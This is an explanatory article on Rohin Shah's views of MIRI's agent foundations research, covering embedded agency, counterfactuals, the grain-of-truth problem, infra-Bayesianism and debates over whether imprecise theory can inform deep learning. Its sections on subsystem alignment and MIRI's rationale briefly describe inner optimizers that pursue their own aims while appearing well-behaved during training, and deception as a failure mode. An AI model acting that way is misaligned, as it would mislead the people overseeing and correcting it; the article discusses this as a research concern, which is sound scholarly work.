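# Rohin Shah on MIRI's agent foundations research and prosaic alignment

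## MIRI's agent foundations research and the reasons given for it

Agent foundations is a line of research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. It uses mathematics and logic to work out what reasoning, decision and agency are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, started this research and also called it "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued since 2018 that it probably won't do much to make deep-learning systems safe. Both sides think advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about what to study beforehand.

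Shah earned his doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he worked on systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what that person wants. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, interviewed him in June 2026, the host introduced him as DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) Shah stressed that his opinions were his alone. Many of his remarks on MIRI come from the Alignment Newsletter, which he created and in which he summarised new work and added a short opinion. The audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, describes the newsletter as weekly; the most recent recording is of issue 173, from July 2022.

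MIRI is older than most of the field. Nate Soares, then its executive director, described a group "thinking in the long term about artificial intelligence" in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk at Google.

The work that Shah prefers is called prosaic alignment, a name that comes from another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano. In 2016 Christiano wrote about "prosaic" AGI, meaning AI that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, using roughly today's machine-learning methods and a great deal of computing power. Prosaic alignment is the task of aligning such a system. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent and thought this was ample reason to start working on alignment, because most of what developers would learn while building it would not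 change the alignment problem much. Shah, describing his own view in an early exchange, instead wrote of "direct alignment of ML [machine learning] techniques".

### Agents outside and inside their environment

The standard theory of rational action treats an agent as something separate from the world it acts on. AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the cleanest example. At each step the agent sends out an action *a* and gets back an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computable one, each in the form of a program *q* that turns actions into observations and rewards. At step *k*, with the last step being *m*, it chooses

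$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers the programs that output exactly the given observations and rewards when the machine *U* runs them on a given series of actions. This excludes programs that conflict with what the agent has already seen. Each remaining program of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so simple explanations dominate. A ten-bit program counts for about a thousandth and a twenty-bit program for about a millionth. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima represent the agent's planning, which averages over the observations and rewards that might follow an action, assumes the best action after that, and continues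 to step *m*.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), both then at MIRI, call an agent "dualistic" if it is separate from its environment. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI has the same advantages, but it is uncomputable and so can't be run. It considers only computable environments, which excludes any world that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant say AIXI makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want the same understanding of an agent like Emmy, who is part of her environment.

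Emmy is their embedded agent, meaning she is part of the environment she acts in, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. She has no screen or controller, and there is no clear boundary between her and the world. She can't store an accurate model of everything around her, since she has to fit inside the environment she is modelling. She can examine and improve her own workings, but may damage them in the attempt. These complications are connected. For instance, if the world is big enough to contain a second copy of Emmy, both copies make the same decision, and it becomes unclear what counts as her output.

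Demski and Garrabrant sort the open questions into four areas but warn that they are really one problem. *Decision theory* is about what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world that the agent may be able to deduce beforehand. The difficulty lies in counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent took an action it does not in fact take. Because of this difficulty, a simple logical agent with a free choice between $5 and $10 can end up taking the $5. *Embedded world-models* is about how an agent can learn about a world too large for it to represent. The true description is then never among the hypotheses it tests, although the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that it is. *Robust delegation* is about how an agent can ensure that a much more intelligent successor, which it either builds or becomes, keeps serving the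 original goals. *Subsystem alignment* is about keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole, including parts that do their own optimising and that nobody intended to create.

The last of these is the most clearly connected to machine learning. Demski and Garrabrant see a danger in any search through a space rich enough to contain agents, because the search may find something that has its own aims and a reason to appear well-behaved. Training a large neural network fits that description. MIRI's staff knew that the other three areas were less closely related to what engineers currently do.

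### What MIRI hoped to gain

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studies decision theory because counterfactuals and a few related puzzles mark "holes or anomalies in our current best understanding of what high-quality reasoning is", not because it wants to install a decision theory in an AI. He compared the situation to building a machine that reasons well about probabilities without knowing any probability theory. Somebody might manage this by enough trial and error, as evolution did when it produced human beings, but they would be "flying blind". They could not tell in advance which kinds of design were promising, predict how safe a particular design would be, or trace a failure to its root cause. Bensinger argued that counterfactual reasoning is central to what people mean by AGI, so a developer who doesn't understand it is in the same position.

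Bensinger also relays a more mathematical version from Soares. Let *f* be a function that takes the AI's next action, encoded as a number, and outputs how good the universe would be if the AI took that action. The whole AI problem is then to find an input that makes the output large. Nobody can calculate *f* exactly, even with all the relevant facts, because the calculation is far too long. The agent has to estimate the result, and MIRI calls this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. Decision theory is needed to define *f*, because "if the AI took that action" is a counterfactual that can be read in several ways, and an agent that uses the wrong reading goes wrong however well it optimises.

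This explains why the questions are deep, but it doesn't yet connect them with any accident that a real system might have. Soares did not claim a one-to-one connection. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa 2020), Issa Rice's collection of the public arguments about MIRI's research, quotes him as expecting the work to help "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes". The failure modes he listed include deception, goals that shift over time, and "edge instantiation", in which a system satisfies its instructions by some extreme solution that nobody wanted. He thought a basic grasp of counterfactual reasoning would improve developers' general understanding of the first AGI systems, which would make each of these failures easier to deal with. Soares worried most about small mistakes early in a design. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text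 string in C with a null character instead of storing the string's length, a decision that still causes security holes.

MIRI's best-known explanation compares its research to the physics behind rockets. Bensinger uses the comparison briefly, saying that designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering that gravity follows an inverse-square law, but the designer is far better off knowing the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote a whole dialogue about it, set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's physics. Beth, who works at a mathematical institute, tells the sceptical Alfonso that nobody knows how to aim a rocket so that it reaches the Moon, and that pointing the nose at the Moon doesn't work. Alfonso supposes the pilot can steer on the way. He asks why the institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth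 for ever, when no one plans to travel by cannon. Beth agrees that no one does, but says that anybody able to plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, and so far nobody can solve it. An essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, makes the same comparison. It separates getting the rocket off the Earth, deciding where it should land, and working out how to reach that spot, which is the job that corresponds to MIRI's research.

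The analogy describes very well how MIRI saw its own work, but as an argument it relies on hindsight, because the reader already knows that there was a short, exact law of gravitation to find. Much of the critics' disagreement is about whether agency has any comparable law.

Not all of MIRI's researchers expected such a law. In a remark that Rice quotes, Demski wrote, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about the things people describe with words like "agency" and "intelligence", and safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while he remained confused. Yudkowsky expected that whatever carried over into a real AI would have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and would not include the complicated mathematics around it. MIRI calls the shared aim deconfusion, which means replacing muddled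 concepts with ones clear enough to reason with.

### Three cases for the research

These statements don't obviously form one argument, and by 2020 the two sides were often answering claims that nobody had made. In June of that year, Rice tried to sort this out by describing three "worlds", each with its own case for the claim that agent foundations is the overriding priority in technical alignment research. Rice left aside the much weaker claim that the work is interesting and adds something.

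In the first, the research helps only by making developers less confused about counterfactuals and logical uncertainty, so that they are better at foreseeing, explaining and fixing safety problems. The theory doesn't have to become precise or complete for this to work.

The second case requires a theory precise enough for someone to build an agent from the ground up and understand why it works. The builders may use whatever methods are safest, even outside mainstream machine learning. Such a theory would not yield exact predictions about a trained neural network, but it might help people predict roughly what rational agents do, including trained ones.

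In the third and most ambitious case, the theory could be used to analyze how any agent will behave, including one produced by a training process nobody understands. Rice distinguishes this from the second case in logical terms. The second case requires only that there exist some agent we can understand and predict satisfactorily, while the third requires this of all agents.

Rice thought that MIRI's people held the first case or the second, and mostly did not hold the third, though some critics may have supposed they did. The evidence for the first is remarks by Soares, Demski, Yudkowsky and Bensinger about becoming less confused. The evidence for the second is another comment by Demski and MIRI's habit of citing Turing, Shannon and Maxwell as precedents, all of whom produced exact mathematical theories. Rice was not confident about any of this, since the same people seemed to say different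 things in different places. Bensinger replied that the first two cases sounded approximately right to him and that nobody could expect to have the third in the critical period when AGI is new. He had not checked this with MIRI's researchers, who differed among themselves. Vanessa Kosoy, who has her own mathematical research programme, also found the third too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. John Wentworth disagreed with both of them. He was mainly working towards a theory that can take in an arbitrary agent, and he expected to find the problem solvable.

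The strong claim has the form "A and (B or (C and D) or E)". A is that work on aligning machine-learning systems directly is not promising. B is that even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI. C is that a precise theory exists to be found, D is that people could use it for alignment, and E is that a theory predicting arbitrary agents can be found. MIRI needs only one of the three alternatives in the brackets, so a critic who disputes that part has to argue against all three. Shah tries to do this by doubting that a precise theory will be found and that an imprecise one can extend far enough to help.

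A critic who can show that A is false does not need the bracket. Christiano had already argued against A in 2016. He reported that some MIRI researchers believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that only a much deeper understanding of intelligence would suffice. He answered that a claim of impossibility has to rule out every solution anyone might think of, and that no existing argument was nearly rigorous enough to do this.

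## Shah's newsletter opinions on Embedded Agency and decision theory

*Embedded Agency* first came out as a series of posts in late 2018, and Shah commented on them in his newsletter as they appeared. Issue 31 (5 November) covers decision theory, world-models and robust delegation, and issue 32 (12 November) covers subsystem alignment and MIRI's reasons for doing the work. His comments are quick notes from someone in a neighbouring field, and he put the same warning above his opinions on decision theory and on world-models: "Ramblings about topics I haven't thought about much." A few months earlier, in issue 16, he had praised a result about coordination between agents but declined to guess whether it mattered for alignment, because it wasn't his area.

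### The $5 and the $10

The central example in the decision theory post is an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write both the agent and its universe as short programs, each with access to the other's code. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10.

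This looks sensible, and one would expect no such proof to exist. But let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. Given enough time the agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. In that case *P* is true. The first half holds because the universe really does pay $5. The second half holds because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.
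3. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true. The agent knows both programs and can prove this much by itself.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, says that a system able to prove "a proof of *P* would make *P* true" is also able to prove *P*. With □ standing for "it is provable that", this is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

5. So *P* does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

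The agent has made no logical error. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and thinking longer won't help.

A similar problem arises in probability theory. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that action probability zero, so calculating what would follow from taking it means dividing zero by zero. If the agent is slightly uncertain, it can do the calculation, but the answer may still not be sensible. For example, an agent that nearly always turns left may reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect turning right to end in disaster. Forcing the agent to experiment at random is better, but it then learns what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard whose interviewer can read his source code. He might get away with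 one random theft, but the interviewer wouldn't hire him if he stole habitually.

Shah was pessimistic about finding a "correct" counterfactual at all. People can say what would happen if they took the $10, but not what would happen if 2 + 2 were 3. They disagree about what would happen if a country legalised drugs, since it isn't clear whether to imagine that public opinion has changed as well. He guessed that people build causal models of some parts of the world, especially their own actions, but not of things like arithmetic. A disagreement about a counterfactual would then be a disagreement about the causal model. He recognised that this leaves open where causal models come from, and suggested that people may favour simple models and have enough data about the world to end up with much the same one.

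A causal model handles the choice between the two bills. The payout depends on which bill the agent takes, and the agent evaluates an action by setting that choice directly, ignoring whatever would have led to it. If the agent sets the choice to $10, the payout is $10.

Ignoring the causes of the choice also leads to trouble in Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Setting your choice by hand doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, but people who reason this way mostly find the closed box empty. Shah admitted that his proposal would struggle with most problems of this kind, at least if "cause" has its everyday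 meaning. "Maybe this is okay, maybe not, I'm not sure," he wrote. He could imagine the idea clarifying how to decide well in our universe, where causes seem important and easy to infer, but it did not resolve his confusion about good decisions in general.

This gap matters more for agents that often deal with copies or good models of themselves. People rarely do, but a program can run in thousands of copies, and others can read its code.

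Demski and Garrabrant expected the reply that no counterfactual is correct. They allow that agents may invent their counterfactuals, but real agents still do something that works, and nobody can yet write down what it is. They use the $5 bill example to show the confusion in a case where everything about the world is known, not to predict that intelligent machines will get stuck on the bill. On this reading, Shah's causal models are a possible answer to MIRI's question and give no reason to stop asking it.

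### A true hypothesis that the agent cannot hold

Shah found the next problem harder. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment, gives each one a prior probability, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. If the set includes the true environment, game theorists say the prior has a "grain of truth". An embedded agent's prior normally has none, because the agent is too small to hold a full model of a world that includes itself.

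Some of the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning survive this. If π(*h*) is the agent's initial trust in hypothesis *h*, and *h*(*e*) is the probability that *h* gives to the evidence, then the agent's own probability *m*(*e*) for that evidence is at least π(*h*) times *h*(*e*). Taking logarithms,

$$-\log m(e) \le -\log h(e) - \log \pi(h)$$

So an agent that starts by giving a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,024 never falls more than ten bits behind it in total, however long they both predict. But this bound compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, which may all be bad.

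Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. The odds rise and fall without limit, so the agent becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching forever without learning that the coin is fair. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the possible failures, along with badly calibrated probabilities and wrong conclusions about what causes what.

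Issue 32 adds a complication from a later version of the post. In rock-paper-scissors, if a player predicts the opponent's move and picks the winning reply, the opponent can predict that reply and change moves, which makes the original prediction false. Ordinary game theory avoids this problem by treating the players as separate from the world again. MIRI's "reflective oracles" let agents hold consistent probabilistic beliefs about one another, but only if the agents already know every logical consequence of what they know.

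Shah called the grain of truth problem one of those he was most confused about. He knew from machine learning that a model with the wrong assumptions built in can give very bad results, and he couldn't see how to deal with this even approximately. If the evidence rules out every hypothesis, a Bayesian agent is left with whichever one it has disproved least, and a logical agent gets an error. For decision theory, he could name rough solutions that don't obviously fail as systems get more capable, such as learning causal models or learning from experience which ways of deciding work well. For the grain of truth problem, he could only suggest that an agent that learns a model of its environment by reinforcement learning (training by reward) doesn't obviously fail at scale either.

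The two problems are harder to separate than this suggests, because Shah's rough solution for decision theory is to learn a causal model, and learning causal structure can go wrong when the truth is missing from the hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant similarly argue that even with the right theory of counterfactuals, Bayesian learning gives little assurance that an agent will act well unless the prior assigns the truth some probability.

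He had less to say about robust delegation, although it was much closer to his own work on the relation between a human and an AI acting for them. He wrote that his thoughts would take a while to untangle and that he hoped to set many of them out in his own series of posts on value learning. A later draft opinion for the newsletter gives some idea of his position. It discussed the point that humans are embedded agents too, so an AI can't assume that all keyboard input reflects its user's wishes, since a cat might have walked across the keyboard. Shah agreed that any formal account of human values would benefit from progress on embeddedness, but he didn't think anyone needed a formal account and expected a common-sense understanding to be enough.

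### Subagents and inner optimizers

Subsystem alignment is where Shah agreed with MIRI most. He split the post in two and accepted only the second half.

The first half concerns parts that an agent creates on purpose. An agent that builds houses might hand the stairs to a subagent that cares only about stairs, and the two could conflict. Shah thought this assumed that a subagent must have long-term goals. A subagent could instead work for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. For example, when Shah writes the newsletter, he just tries to write a good one and hardly thinks about his wider aims, yet he doesn't recheck every word until the email goes out. He wasn't sure why, but thought that perhaps an unfamiliar strategy makes him consult his wider aims, or perhaps the goal comes with a time limit. Either way, it seemed wrong to him to describe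 "newsletter-Rohin" as having a long-term preference for the best possible newsletter.

This is a fair objection to the idea that an agent's parts work against each other, but it doesn't weaken MIRI's case much. Demski and Garrabrant say in the 2019 text that subsystems designed by people, or subgoals an AI sets up explicitly, might not be very difficult to align, and they worry more about subsystems that arise through search.

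The search that trains a neural network may produce an inner optimizer, whose own goal correlates with high scores during training but not afterward. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced human beings, who want many other things. In 2018, Shah already agreed "quite strongly" with this part, the MIRI concern most directly tied to deep learning. He thought a good solution to a complex problem could well involve an optimizer that adjusts to different circumstances, and he suggested imagining OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game *Dota 2*. He considered inner optimizers quite likely, though not guaranteed, and possibly catastrophic if nobody kept them in check.

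### Whether there is a clean theory to find

The series ends with a note by Garrabrant on why MIRI studies these problems. He presents them as puzzles to be curious about and says there is no obvious path from them to particular accidents. He worries that people will still be relying on confused concepts when much smarter systems arrive. He thinks researchers who try directly to prevent accidents will be tempted to rely on those concepts to make progress.

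Shah was "definitely on board" with research driven by curiosity. His main disagreement was over whether anyone could write down a "nice, clean formulation" of embedded agents and intelligence, which he was less confident about than MIRI, or than MIRI as he perceived it. He wouldn't have been surprised to learn that intelligence depends a good deal on the environment it works in, a point he credited to Richard Ngo's essay on realism about rationality. He wasn't particularly confident of this and saw reasonable room for disagreement. He certainly wouldn't want to move everyone at MIRI to applied alignment work.

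Later accounts of the dispute can easily leave out that last remark. Shah doubted that one kind of success was likely, but he thought it sensible for some people to keep trying.

In the same issue he defended ideal theories against a harsher critic. The blogger nostalgebraist had commented under Demski and Garrabrant's post *Embedded World-Models* (2018) and then expanded the comment into an essay. Let *S* be the set of all strategies that a real agent could carry out. nostalgebraist argued that theories of ideal rationality typically recommend a rule *R*, which is to search through all of *S* and follow whatever does best. But *R* usually takes too many resources to belong to *S*. A real agent just carries out one member of *S*, and any averaging or searching it can do already happens inside that strategy. The ideal theory describes only the extra benefit of the averaging or searching that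 the agent can't do. A strong chess player may make the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results, but isn't following that procedure, even approximately. nostalgebraist concluded that taking embeddedness seriously would make theories of this type "irrelevant or useless".

One commenter also answered with a chess example. The perfect method, minimax search, examines every line of play to the end of the game and is far too slow to run. But a program that looks a limited number of moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays well. nostalgebraist replied that the same ideal can have many cut-down versions, some good and some terrible, and that no one can tell from the ideal which ones are good.

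Shah broadly agreed with the argument but rejected its strong conclusion. His counterexample was Bayes' rule, which specifies how much evidence should shift one's trust between hypotheses. People can use it with the three or four hypotheses they can think of. He argued that practical strategies still look like search, only over a very restricted set, and that the rule for weighting the candidates still applies. He conceded the point about the more extreme ideal of an agent that also knows all the consequences of its beliefs, which adds little practical advice to ordinary Bayes. The defence works because the useful part of Bayes' rule is small and applies to any number of hypotheses. It leaves open whether a theory of embedded agency would have a similar part.

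### Later opinions

Shah continued reviewing this research for another three years, and his opinion of it improved. Issue 82 covers functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. The philosopher Will MacAskill had objected, among other things, that there is no clear fact about when two agents run similar procedures. Shah agreed that nobody had a precise definition of similarity, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to program the theory into an AI. But he said he would be "shocked" if the intuitive idea of similarity turned out to be irrelevant, and he thought the theory could still clarify how one ought to reason. MIRI's own staff gave a similar reason for studying decision theory.

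Issue 127 of Shah's newsletter covers Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's way of comparing different boundaries between an agent and its environment. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, a set of possible worlds, and a function that says which world results from each pair of options. If Alice and Bob can each press a button, one frame treats them together as the agent, and another treats Alice as the agent and Bob as part of her environment. Shah liked having a formal version of something people had discussed loosely for years, and he credited the work with "real progress on conceptual understanding". One of his checks on foundational theory is whether he can explain its main results without difficult notation. He could do this for most of the results here, but not for the general definition of a subagent, so he left it out. He also told readers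 not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

Infra-Bayesianism addresses the problem that had confused Shah most. Its co-author Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed on AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research, described embedded agency as closely related to the missing grain of truth. Shah wrote in issue 143 that this interview had finally helped him understand the theory well enough to summarise it. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent's hypotheses can describe only part of the world. For instance, it might believe that every second bit of a sequence comes from a biased coin and have no view about the rest. The agent therefore has a set of probability distributions, where a Bayesian has one, and it picks the action with the best worst-case expected result across that set.

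Suppose an agent observes something that distribution A gave a 50 per cent chance and distribution B gave a 1 per cent chance. If the agent updates only by scaling each distribution by the chance it gave, the value it expects under B shrinks the most. B then becomes the worst case and determines the agent's decision, even though the evidence counts against B. The theory corrects this by also recording how much value the agent would have had if the observation had gone the other way. With one further device, the theory performs much like updateless decision theory on a variety of hard decision problems. An agent following updateless decision theory does whatever its earlier self would have committed to.

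Shah called infra-Bayesianism "significant progress" towards understanding embedded agency, though he didn't yet feel that he understood the problem any better. He was puzzled by its reliance on the worst case, which nothing seemed to require. He suspected that other rules would work too, and if so, he wanted to know what the successful ones had in common. Others have since applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out that classical methods assume an environment that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. This assumption fails when people, predictors or other AI agents anticipate what the agent will do. They report an advantage in the worst case, which infra-Bayesian agents are designed to plan for.

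These later opinions don't retract Shah's doubt about a clean formulation or describe a route from the theory to a trained network. Issue 163, from September 2021, comes closest to describing one. It covers Garrabrant's finite factored sets, a theory of how to infer causation when nobody has specified the variables beforehand. The theory therefore bears on the question of where causal models come from, which Shah had left open in 2018. He introduced it by noting that deep learning is powerful because networks learn their own features from data, while existing theories of causal inference need somebody to supply the features. Later in the issue he returned to the plan of applying the theory to learned features and embedded agency, and reported that apart from a few examples of causal inference "we actually haven't done that yet".

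## The argument that imprecise theory cannot reach deep-learning systems

In September 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published the essay that Shah credited later that year. It compares momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence. Momentum has an exact equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness has no such equation, although biology makes no sense without it. To work out an organism's fitness from its traits, a biologist would have to describe nearly all of the organism, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo calls the view that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness "realism about rationality". Someone who holds this view will find it natural to think, for example, that there is one ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are a serious flaw even if they never cause trouble.

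Ngo was sceptical of agent foundations, partly because intelligence is so messy in people, animals and neural networks. He wrote the essay to explain his doubts rather than justify them, and he was happy for others to work from the opposite view.

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, later reviewed the essay and disliked it. He put himself and MIRI nearer to fitness than to momentum, but he didn't think the choice mattered much, since biologists find fitness important without caring exactly how real it is. He compared MIRI to someone telling biologists who had noticed all the similarities between animals that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, and the critics to people answering that biologists didn't need it. Shah preferred a version of the analogy in which what makes animals fit is a fascinating question, but someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should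 study what happens when an animal takes one.

Shah and Demski disagreed partly because Shah had in mind the fitness of particular organisms, while Demski meant the whole theory of evolution, including its mathematics. Shah corrected his comment and conceded that the mathematics of natural selection, together with genetics, had probably been very influential in medicine. He attributed this influence to their very precise predictions, so the concession was consistent with his argument.

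Ngo welcomed the review and restated his doubt that "perfect rationality", the limit of ever greater intelligence, is a coherent idea. He thought MIRI mostly studied that limit. Demski answered that agent foundations had inherited the ideal from older decision theory and was trying to break it down. His example was logical induction, MIRI's theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved. Ngo still expected little from starting with an ideal and making it more realistic, since a more realistic version of an incoherent idea probably isn't useful either.

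### Shah's three claims and three premises

Shah told Demski that MIRI seemed unusually confident of three things: that people can learn more about the rationality of ideal agents, that this will let them build AI systems they understand better than today's, and that it will come in time to affect real systems. He agreed that there is more to learn and somewhat agreed that it would help, but he did not think it would come in time. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing, but he was much more pessimistic about managing without the theory, so he worked as if there would be time. MIRI has since moved away from agent foundations because of the timing problem, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024).

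Shah's reason for only "somewhat" agreeing that the theory would help turned into the main argument of the exchange. Issa Rice's notes on the debate, *Something like realism about rationality*, break it into three premises:

1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AGI systems are two or more levels above MIRI's theories.
3. MIRI's theories will always be relatively imprecise.

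Shah said he held all of this "with weak confidence". The conclusion depends on every premise, so a defender of MIRI needs to refute only one.

### Building one level up, and two

Shah argues for the first premise by looking at how groups of people make complicated things. A programmer who writes *x* + *y* in Python can assume the result will be the sum. In C, the programmer has to remember that an integer has a maximum size and a larger sum will "overflow", but can still ignore how the machine adds numbers bit by bit. Programmers can work on top of a layer like this because they rarely have to think about what is underneath. This matters even more in a group, because explaining every exception to colleagues takes a lot of time and effort.

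Shah thought imprecise theories were good for conclusions whose explanation still mentions the theory directly, and for very little beyond them. The advice not to overuse antibiotics is such a conclusion. It follows from the theory of evolution in one step, because bacteria that resist the drug survive and multiply. Search engines are much further removed from logic gates, the tiny circuits that combine ones and zeros. Engineers could not have built search engines without logic gates, but it would be hopeless to explain how a search engine works by talking only about the gates. The gates behave so predictably that people could add many layers on top and forget about the gates themselves.

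Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, gave a reason why errors should build up. Each extra layer adds requirements that can fail independently, so the chance that nothing fails shrinks exponentially. As an invented example, suppose each layer depends on five independent requirements, and each requirement holds with probability 0.9. All the requirements hold 59 per cent of the time with one layer, but only 35 per cent of the time with two. If each requirement holds with probability 0.999, the figures are 99.5 per cent and 99.0 per cent, so the second layer makes almost no difference.

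Filan, who had interned at MIRI and had friends there but didn't work there or research agent foundations, nevertheless disagreed with Shah about what people can build on a rough theory. He noted that business schools teach inexact theories of how to run a company, and recalled a study in which management advice raised the productivity of firms in developing countries. He also cited the founders of the United States, who argued at length about how a state could secure liberty and used their theory to build a government, though the theory wasn't complete enough to produce a perfect one. Shah agreed that such theories had been worth developing, and said that the things built on them were "one level above" the theories.

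That answer is a little too easy, because nobody in the exchange gave a rule for counting levels. Without one, Shah can count almost any success of a rough theory as level one. Rice's summary makes the problem worse by defining a precise theory as one that extends to two or more levels. This makes the first premise true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on the other two. Shah's wording is better because it ties precision to the accuracy of a theory's predictions, which people can check separately.

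Demski also drew an objection from computer security, where people become confident in a system through an argument with few assumptions, each very likely. Nobody there does it by modelling attackers exactly, and a system that relied on such a model would probably be less safe. In terms of the invented numbers, an argument that needs only two independent assumptions, each 99 per cent likely, succeeds 98 per cent of the time however rough everything else is. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, which is at least one level above the theory, so it is hard even to state them and nearly impossible to be very confident in them. This reply doesn't refute Demski's method of reaching confidence, but he still needs an example of an assumption that comes from agent foundations and applies to a trained network.

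David Manheim, commenting on Rice's post, thought the argument misunderstood precision. He argued that moving up a level always loses some accuracy, even from an exact theory, and that a theory is good to build on when people can calculate how much they are losing. Economists can use the assumption that people are perfectly rational, though they know it is false, because they can begin to estimate how wrong it is. Behavioural economics describes people more realistically, but Manheim called it "partly useless" for economics because nobody can quantify its errors well enough to model a whole market.

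Filan had made a related point to Shah about error bars. Some of the transistors in his computer can fail without stopping it, because the layers above allow for some failures. In the invented example, a designer who knows that a part works nine times in ten can install three and follow the majority, which is right 97.2 per cent of the time if the parts fail independently. Ten such requirements then all hold 75 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for single parts.

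Shah accepted that error bars would make it easier to build several levels up, but he would have been surprised if a mathematical theory of embedded rationality came with bounds tight enough to be useful. His evidence was generalisation theory, which is meant to predict how well a trained network will do on data it hasn't seen. To his knowledge, it gave no tight bounds for the main successes of deep learning. This is also a fair reply to Manheim, and it moves the dispute from levels in general to the particular theory MIRI might find.

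### The distance from MIRI's theories to an AGI

As Shah understood MIRI's main plan, MIRI would develop a theory, AI researchers would use it to change how they do machine learning, and the new machine learning would lead to safe AGI. He admitted that the two steps from theory to AGI aren't exactly layers of abstraction, but he thought the same principle applied. Rice gave them a separate name, "levels of indirection".

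The difference weakens the argument somewhat. A Python program runs on the layers beneath it, so an error in those layers can ruin the result. A machine-learning researcher who picks up an idea from MIRI, however, can test it, keep the useful part and drop the rest. Much might still be lost when ideas spread this indirectly, but the programming example doesn't show that it must be.

Filan counted the levels differently, using the example of a decision theory based on logical induction. The decision theory is one level above the theory of induction, and the behaviour of several agents that use it is above that. The levels below the theory of induction implement it, first in a machine-learning algorithm, then in numerical software, then in hardware. Filan thought MIRI's papers were abstract enough to have more levels below them than above, and he found the lower levels mostly unproblematic,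 except that deep learning often lacks a good theory. Shah said that machine learning was basically the only level he was worried about. If MIRI planned to build an aligned AGI without it, he would ask when the theory was going to account for computational complexity, the time and memory a calculation needs.

Shah was the first to point out that his argument could also apply to the conceptual safety research he favours, which is no more exact than MIRI's. He said that research on the safety of machine learning is directly about existing systems, so it needs only the first, imprecise layer.

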